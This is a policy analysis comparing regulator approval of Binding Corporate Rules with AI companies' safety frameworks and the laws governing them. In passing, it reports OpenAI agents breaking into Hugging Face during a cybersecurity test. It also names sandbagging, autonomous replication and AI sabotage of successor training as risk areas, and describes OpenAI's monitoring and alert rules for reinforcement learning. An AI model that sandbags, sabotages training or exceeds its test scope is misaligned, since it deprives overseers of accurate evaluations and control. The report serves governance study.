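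The GDPR's list of finable infringements does not include breaking one's own BCRs as such. An authority would probably have to argue that ignoring the rules left the transfer without the safeguards the GDPR requires, or that the conduct directly infringed another article. This shouldn't be difficult in most cases, since so much of the content of BCRs comes from the GDPR. It would be harder if a group broke a voluntary promise to do more than the law requires.

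Withdrawing an approval of BCRs is not straightforward. Article 58 expressly lets authorities withdraw a data protection certification, and Article 45 lets the Commission repeal an adequacy decision, but neither article provides for withdrawing approval of BCRs. Article 46 does let an authority repeal permissions it gave under pre-GDPR law. For newer approvals, an authority might be able to rely on its country's general administrative law. It may not need to, because an order suspending the data flows would remove most of the approval's practical benefit while leaving the approval in place.

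### The enforcement record

Four English-language web searches found no case in which an authority had fined a company for breaching its approved BCRs, or had suspended or withdrawn an approval. The searches did not cover the authorities' registers in full, or any news archives, court records or sources in other languages. They would still very likely have found a nine-figure fine against a multinational for breaking its approved rules, because privacy lawyers would have written about it extensively, but they could easily have missed a reprimand published only in Hungarian.

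The EDPB's public registers show little about how approved rules are enforced. The EDPB's entry *BMW* shows that the Bavarian authority approved the carmaker's controller rules for employee data in 2014, but has no information on whether the company has followed them since. The EDPB's *Decisions taken by supervisory authorities and courts* lists approvals, such as the Belgian authority's of Kuwait Petroleum's rules in May 2026, but it covers matters that went through the consistency mechanism, so an ordinary national fine might not appear there.

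Authorities do punish companies over data transfers. The Croatian authority fined a telecommunications operator €4.5 million, partly over regular transfers to Serbia (AZOP, *Administrative Fine of EUR 4.5 Million Imposed on a Telecommunications Operator*, 2025). Serbia has no adequacy decision, so the operator needed BCRs, standard clauses or another recognised safeguard. The Dutch authority fined the company behind the ride-hailing app Yango €100 million for sending European users' data to Russia, according to a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, *Yango Hit With €100 Million Fine*. A general reluctance to enforce the transfer rules therefore can't explain the absence of BCR cases.

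A more favourable explanation is that groups with BCRs mostly comply. But each of them chose to go through a long review when it could have signed the Commission's standard clauses, and a company willing to do that probably had a capable privacy department before it applied. So even if BCR holders break the law less often, approval may not be the cause.

Authorities may also have punished breaches of BCRs as breaches of other rules. If a group's office abroad leaks data because of poor security, the group has broken its BCRs, but the authority may well find it easier to cite the GDPR's article on security. The decision might then mention the BCRs only in passing or not at all. Authorities can also settle a problem informally, and a group that finds a breach in its own audit may fix it before anyone outside hears of it.

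The most worrying possibility is that the authorities rarely check whether groups follow their rules. They see audit results only if they ask, and the group's own staff are best placed to notice a missed audit or an empty training programme. Approval might also make an authority reluctant to act, because if it fines a group for a flaw in its rules, it may have to explain why it or another authority accepted them. The split between approving and supervising authorities should weaken this effect.

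We can't tell from the lack of known cases which of these explanations is right, or how much each contributes. Finding out would require the authorities' inspection files, or at least a count of how often they have asked for a BCR audit report and a record of what they did after reading it. Authorities have strong formal powers over BCRs, but so far there is no well-known example of one using them against a company for breaking the rules it wrote.

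## AI safety frameworks and the laws that apply to them

A data protection authority can check a corporate group's conduct against the text of the group's rules that the authorities approved. An outsider checking an AI company first has to work out which document to check against. Anthropic has a voluntary policy and a separate document for legal compliance, and OpenAI has announced some of its most important recent rules in blog posts. Several laws now require companies to have a safety framework, but none seems to require approval before a company uses it.

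### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors, and the fourth covers automated research. The RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, where OpenAI's Astra reached Critical.

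Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not be nearly enough, since doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

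For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plan and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it commits only to its own plan. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should make a strong argument that no malicious insider with full access, not even the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment, and improve its internal attempts to break its safeguards. A company could carry out all of these substantial measures and still be unable to make that argument.

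In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, and it can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

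The RSP contains few specific tests. Anthropic says that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It publishes its judgments every three to six months in Risk Reports, which describe what the models can do, what protections are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. This would make approving the RSP difficult for a regulator, because much of what matters about Anthropic's safety decisions would only become clear in reports written after the approval. By contrast, the European authorities can read in a group's BCRs how quickly it must answer a complaint.

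Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

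#### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly unredacted version of the report, and may publish its disagreements. The trust approves the choice of reviewer and can ask for a review at other times.

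METR published a review of this kind, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. It had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

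Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met the research threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), the company based this on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the announcement, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

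Anthropic can declare a threshold met when no existing model has crossed it, but it's then unclear what the declaration requires. The duty to get an external review depends on a *model* having crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that the duty hasn't begun. It may well get the reviews anyway, as it did from METR. But the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the RSP, and nobody outside the company can overrule that interpretation.

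Anthropic had also revised the definition twice that year. In April it clarified that the definition referred to doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway acceleration and a steady pace might stay steady. A group with BCRs might have had to notify the authorities before making a comparable change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose the change, and the board must approve it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

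Some of the year's changes made the RSP stricter. In April, for example, it gave the trust the power to request reviews. Changes can also follow a failure to comply. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, and Anthropic's reason was that rushing made the testing worse. That may be right, but a regulator would probably have wanted to hear the argument before Anthropic changed the deadline.

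Anthropic does have some checks on whether it follows the RSP. About once a year it commissions an outside compliance review, limited to the main procedures and not to whether its decisions were good ones. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 of them see each Risk Report in full. (Until July, all staff with regular clearance did.)

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to build, by January 2027, a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company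 had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Neither measure appears in the roadmap or the updates.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI still seems to be using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it linked to when it declared Astra Critical in September 2026. OpenAI distinguishes High capabilities, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical ones, which could open unprecedented routes. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

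OpenAI is studying several areas besides biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research, but it doesn't yet have good tests for them. They include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help. OpenAI handles persuasion under other policies, but the EU expects companies to treat harmful manipulation as one of the main risks, so what a company leaves out of its framework can matter as much as where it sets its thresholds.

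OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides on them. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase, and to announce the change publicly. Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is similar. A regulator would find it hard to approve such a provision in advance, just as a data protection authority would be unlikely to approve BCRs that let a bank weaken its security whenever a rival bank did.

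Much of what OpenAI now requires of itself is not in the Preparedness Framework. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced new rules for training. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of its earlier model Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the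 activity.

These rules are more specific than many in the framework, and following them takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the amount used to run the monitored models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company said it was working on a framework for this. In November, it published another overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covering safeguards from research to release. Someone who wanted to hold OpenAI to its rules would have to assemble them from these posts and an older framework that the company has said it will change.

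The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" instead of High and Critical. The company sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It tests models at intervals, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches one, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. For AI research capabilities, it also prepares one before large-scale internal use. An internal governance body decides whether the argument is good enough.

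All three companies have thresholds, some form of testing and an internal decision-making body. They differ a good deal in what they test for, so a regulator applying one standard would have to make at least some of them rewrite substantial parts of their frameworks.

### Voluntary commitments from Seoul to the White House

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. Twenty companies signed. CSIS counts these commitments among the lightest of the approaches it compared, and thinks they were probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The signatories could choose their own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for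 breaking them.

They nevertheless helped make it normal for frontier developers to have a safety framework, and legislators then built on these frameworks. GovAI regards them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This helped legislators, who didn't have to invent a system from nothing, and the companies, which were already doing much of what the laws required. It also gave the companies a large influence over the legal standard they would later have to meet.

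The American federal government still relies on voluntary commitments. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Because the commitment is voluntary, it doesn't change who approves a company's framework.

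By then, however, the frameworks were only partly voluntary. California's law requires the large developers it covers to have a framework and follow it, and EU authorities can fine a company whose safety measures fall short. The company still writes the framework and, in the United States, still decides how dangerous a model has to be before its framework requires action.

### California, New York and Illinois

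California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

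The framework duty applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company writes its own framework, which must cover topics including how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It publishes the framework on its website, with redactions for things like trade secrets, and doesn't have to send anyone a draft first. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that companies must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and normally send it a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury,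 they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

No official can reject a framework before it takes effect. The state can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a "compliant" document, so a court could presumably rule against a company whose framework omitted a required topic. The court would have much less basis for deciding that a threshold was too high, because the law doesn't specify where thresholds should be.

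A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which has revenue of just over $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The GDPR's maximum for unlawful transfers is 4%. A court might find many violations in one episode, for example by counting each day or model separately, which could make the total much larger.

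SB 53 expressly makes it an offence, which the state can fine, for a company to break its own framework. The GDPR doesn't do this for BCRs. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they put in their frameworks. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it would comply with SB 53 through a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and much of it grew out of Anthropic's existing practices. The RSP would remain a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

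Under this arrangement, the state could fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but a breach of the RSP alone would not be enough for a fine. Anthropic has a reasonable case for separating the two, because if every published aspiration became a legal duty, a sensible lawyer would advise the company to stop publishing them. But the separation means that Anthropic has not offered the RSP, which is better known and contains the detailed thresholds, to the state for enforcement.

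SB 53 also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them. This could cover the RSP or OpenAI's posts about monitoring. OpenAI could be liable if it had lied about its 30-minute alerts, but a case against it would be harder if it had told the truth in August and quietly relaxed the rule in December. A company that materially changes the framework itself must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic welcomed the law because it would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, though they can still do so openly.

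The state will often depend on employees to find out about breaches. California protects employees from retaliation when they report a violation of the published framework to the authorities. Large developers must also give the relevant staff an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. Article 47 requires no equivalent for BCRs, though the authorities can demand the results of the internal audits that BCRs include.

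According to Kodama and Chen, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is quite similar to SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS notes that it lacks whistleblower protections. As in California, companies write and publish their own frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers and that fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. The law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office might one day develop the expertise to judge a framework, but the Act doesn't require companies to get the office's approval.

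New York and California both came close to requiring outside checks. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required companies to use third-party evaluators, but the legislature removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so companies only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

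Illinois kept the audit requirement. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Otherwise it resembles the California and New York laws, in that the company writes and publishes its own framework. The audits should give outsiders regular evidence about compliance, which the public rarely gets for binding corporate rules. They don't replace a regulator's approval, because an auditor could confirm that a company had carefully followed a framework that was far too weak.

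### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has the regime closest to regulator approval. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act requires these companies to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models, but doesn't specify how. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and others, explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, and were expected to follow it from August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these companies.

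Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory has to write a safety framework. In it, the company must define levels of risk, explain when it would consider a risk unacceptable, and state who within the company is responsible for what. The signatory must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five working days of finalising it, and must also send updates. It also has to give the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of its release. The public may get only a summary.

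Under the Code, companies should have independent evaluators test each new model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators should have adequate staff and computing power and, where the risk calls for it, access to versions of the model with few safeguards. The recommended minimum time for their work is 20 working days. These provisions go beyond the AI Act, which, CSIS notes, does not itself require third-party evaluations.

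So the AI Office receives roughly what a lead authority receives in a BCR application. It gets the full text of the company's rules and can judge them against a detailed public standard. But a lead authority must eventually decide, and the group can't rely on its BCRs until it does. The AI Office can read the framework closely, ask for changes or set it aside without ever making a decision, and the company can release its model in the meantime.

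If the AI Office finds a problem, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For breaches of the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore in effect reject a framework by finding that it doesn't meet the company's duties. But it would first have to spot the weakness and build a case, whereas a data protection authority can withhold its approval until the group fixes the draft.

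The Commission can approve the Code but not each company's framework. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office and a board of national representatives assess whether a code is adequate, and the Commission may then approve it by a formal act that gives it "general validity" throughout the EU. In August 2025 the Commission and the board found the Code adequate, which is a less formal step than approval. The data protection equivalent of either step would be to approve the EDPB's recommendations on what BCRs must contain, and then let each corporate group decide whether its own rules complied.

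#### Companies that don't sign

Meta declined to sign the Code, but the AI Act still applies to it, and it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company that hasn't signed compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies (Kodama and Chen).

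This makes the route outside the Code look more like a BCR application than the route inside it, because the company proposes its own safeguards and the Commission has to assess whether they are adequate. The process would come close to rule approval if the company had to wait for a formal decision before releasing a model, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for that decision or make the company wait. The extra requests also give companies a reason to sign the Code, so few are likely to test how thorough the assessment would be.

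The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal was mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring. It would also have given the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would have increased the office's contact with the large developers, but the proposal did not add a step for the office to approve their frameworks.

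### BCRs and AI safety regimes compared

The company counts in the table are approximate. Any group can apply for BCRs, while the AI laws cover anyone who trains large enough models, which very few companies can afford to do.

| | BCRs | EU AI Act and Code | US state laws | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the rules | The corporate group | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company |
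| Standard applied | Article 47 of the GDPR and the EDPB's recommendations | The AI Act and, for signatories, the Code | A list of topics the framework must cover | Broad promises, with thresholds the company chooses |
| Approver | The lead authority, after an EDPB opinion | Nobody for a framework; the Commission can approve the Code | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can enforce | Data protection authorities, and individuals for some commitments | The Commission, through the AI Office | State authorities | Nobody |
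| Control of changes | Advance notice of significant changes, which may need a new approval; annual notice of others | The company sends updates to the AI Office | The company publishes the new text, in California with reasons within 30 days | The company decides |
| Sanctions | Suspension of transfers; fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Restriction or withdrawal of the model; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California | Damage to reputation |
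| Companies covered | More than 100 groups | Perhaps 5 to 15 | Probably fewer than in the EU | 20 |

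## Four positions on who should check company safety rules

People who agree that AI companies should have written safety rules still disagree about who should check those rules. Some want a regulator to approve the rules first. Others would let companies publish their rules without approval and punish them for breaking them. A third group would have licensed private bodies do the checking. A fourth thinks the government should write the standard itself or approve each model. The proposals before the US Congress in 2026 mostly mix these ideas.

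### A regulator approves the rules

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this model in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) as a way to control corporate crime. He observed that governments can't afford enough inspectors. In 1968 an American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members, while the following year the government regulator inspected only 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. At one drug factory in Australia, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with notice. Insiders can also set traps for staff. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them, which a government inspector had no legal power to do.

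But a company that is better at catching wrongdoing may not want to catch it. Braithwaite thought this was the basic weakness of voluntary self-regulation, which companies commonly ignore once it costs them money with no quick return. His model therefore keeps the company's knowledge and adds compulsion:

1. The government makes each company write rules that fit its own circumstances.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules, or sends them back for revision if they aren't strict enough. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment at this stage.
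3. The company sets up an independent internal group to inspect its operations and enforce the rules.
4. If management overrules this group, its director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet is criminally liable.
5. Government inspectors mainly check that the internal group is independent, efficient and tough, for example by looking at how many offenders the company has disciplined. They inspect directly only where a company is too small to have such a group.
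6. The law punishes violations of the approved rules.

The legislature still sets a minimum, and the agency can't approve rules that fall below it. For instance, Braithwaite suggested that a law could require the mining regulator to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. The company would decide how its mines reached the required level of safety.

BCRs come closer to this model than any current AI regime, but their approval procedure includes no public comment, and Article 47 of the GDPR doesn't require privacy officers to report being overruled. The GDPR also sets no penalty for breaching BCRs as such, whereas California can fine an AI company for breaking its own framework, even though no official approved it.

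The duty to report an overruling might be especially useful in AI. If OpenAI's leadership rejected a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, for example, the head of the group would have to tell the regulator. The regulator would then know which decisions to look into without having to test every model itself.

#### The accounting example

Braithwaite used company accounts to show why private rules can be easier to prosecute than public ones. Most countries could prosecute a company whose accounts were not "true and fair" or did not follow "accepted accounting standards". In practice these phrases protected defendants, because accountants disagreed about what they meant and a company could easily find an eminent one to testify that its methods were acceptable.

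Lawmakers could have written detailed rules instead, but no single set would suit a bank, a manufacturer and a backyard business. They generally chose vague standards that were hard to enforce over precise ones that made companies less efficient.

Braithwaite proposed that each company write its own accounting rules. The rules would have to keep the company accountable to the public and its accounts reasonably comparable with those of other companies. Once an agency had ratified the rules and investors could read them, any violation would by definition be an unacceptable practice.

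Suppose a company's ratified rules require it to write off a customer's debt after 180 days, but it keeps a 300-day-old debt on its books to make its profits look higher. The prosecutor only needs the date of the invoice to show that the company broke its own rule, whereas under the "true and fair" standard she would have to argue with the company's expert about whether the customer might still pay.

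A law requiring "adequate monitoring" of AI training would lead to the same dispute between expert witnesses. If a regulator had ratified OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing its most serious alerts, and the law punished breaches, a court could apply that limit much more easily than the "adequate monitoring" standard.

The analogy only works if someone knows what the specific rule should be. Accountants had long experience of valuing unpaid debts, but Anthropic says it can't yet define its capability thresholds precisely. If a regulator insisted on precise tests, it might get rules that made violations easy to prosecute but measured the wrong thing.

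#### Tailored rules and their critics

Braithwaite also defended setting stricter rules for some companies than for others. A company compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $100,000, so a company that thinks only about money will follow a rule that costs $80,000 but not one that costs $120,000. Tightening a uniform rule therefore improves the conduct of companies that still comply but leads others to break it. A regulator that approves rules one company at a time can set stricter rules for those that can comply cheaply.

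The regulator could also let one company replace an old test with a better method without worrying that every other company would demand to drop the test too. Braithwaite thought precedent would matter much less when each company answered only for its own rules. BCR sessions give some reason to doubt this, since what the authorities accept from one group may affect later applications.

The usual objection to rule approval is that officials don't know enough about frontier AI to send a framework back for the right reasons, so approval would give weak rules official endorsement. *From Principles to Rules* partly answers this objection. Its recommendations assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. That seems plausible, since finding fault with a document is usually easier than drafting one,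 but it doesn't show that regulators could assess frameworks well enough to justify making companies wait for approval.

### Companies publish their rules and answer for them

California relies on disclosure and penalties rather than prior permission. Scott Singer and twelve co-writers make the case for this approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide published a year after SB 53 passed. They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly. An early law may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed to serious risks.

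SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because companies have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work.

On this view, starting with regulator approval would be a mistake. A regulator approving frameworks today would have to decide what a good one looks like before anyone has much evidence, and companies would then have a reason to stick to the approved text. If companies can try different practices in public, the state can see which ones work and write a stricter law later.

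Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but don't think it is enough. They say California will need better ways to evaluate AI, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They also treat the level of detail in company frameworks as an open question. If the state demanded a lot of detail and regularly challenged frameworks that lacked it, SB 53 would differ less from rule approval in practice.

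(Some of the people who worked on the guide have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, as the guide discloses. One writer is now at Anthropic and another at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI.)

Another argument is political. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most pro-regulatory ones had made little progress, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Someone who wants AI companies under legal duties soon might reasonably support a bill that can pass. But a law that matches what companies already do may not change their conduct much.

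Critics doubt the "verify" half, because checking that a company follows its framework proves little if the framework is weak. If a company can be fined for breaking its promises but nobody reviews what it promises, it can also protect itself by promising less. Publication lets researchers and journalists expose a weak framework, but whether that puts enough pressure on the company depends on how much customers, investors or voters care about the findings.

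### Licensed private bodies do the checking

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that government rules have a serious technical deficit and industry standards have a serious democratic one. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough. Technical standards for AI involve choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation, and private companies aren't accountable to the public for those choices. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, and they first circulated the idea in 2019.

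Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents from self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes, and audits them afterwards. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator. For example, a private regulator of banks might build machine-learning tools and require its clients to let the tools sample their transactions automatically.

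Hadfield and Clark expect competition among the private regulators to produce better technology for checking AI, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. They say their model goes further towards effective regulation than enforced self-regulation does. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each, and governments could recognise each other's standards. That could be much quicker than the joint review of BCRs.

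An obvious worry is that companies will shop for the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That could work for bank fraud, where there are plenty of cases to count. It would be much harder for AI catastrophes, since five years without one could mean that a private regulator was excellent or just that its clients were lucky. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, and for that it would need much of the expertise it was trying to buy. (Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.)

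Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. A developer could join a private body authorised by the government, which would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed when a customer misused the developer's model could not sue the developer in tort, the law of compensation for injuries. Ball wants several of these bodies to compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by lowering standards, because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough.

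Ball would also have private bodies oversee the company rather than individual models, since developers update their models almost weekly. This makes his scheme closer to BCRs than most AI proposals are. But to persuade companies to join, it would take a legal claim away from victims of misuse, who would get very little protection in return if a private body's standard turned out to be too low.

#### The FRONTIER Act

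The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, would make a compulsory version of this idea federal law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), creates three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

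| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
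| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so federal officials could raise the standard without approving each document. A company that broke its framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, whereas it is unclear whether California's law counts penalties by the day.

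For the largest companies, the verifier has a harder job than an ordinary auditor, who only checks compliance. The verifier must report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

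This is the kind of value judgment that Hadfield and Clark wanted to reserve for accountable public bodies. Verifiers might disagree about whether a useful medical model justifies a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. Regulations could narrow such disagreements, but the bill as written would leave much of the trade-off to the verifier.

The government would apply something like rule approval to the verifiers. To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan of its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. A verifier has a strong reason to report problems, because it loses its licence if models it has verified fail to reach an acceptable level of safety, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. The developer, however, can use its framework before anyone approves it.

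The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. In exchange for these federal duties, states could not impose new ones on the same subjects. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

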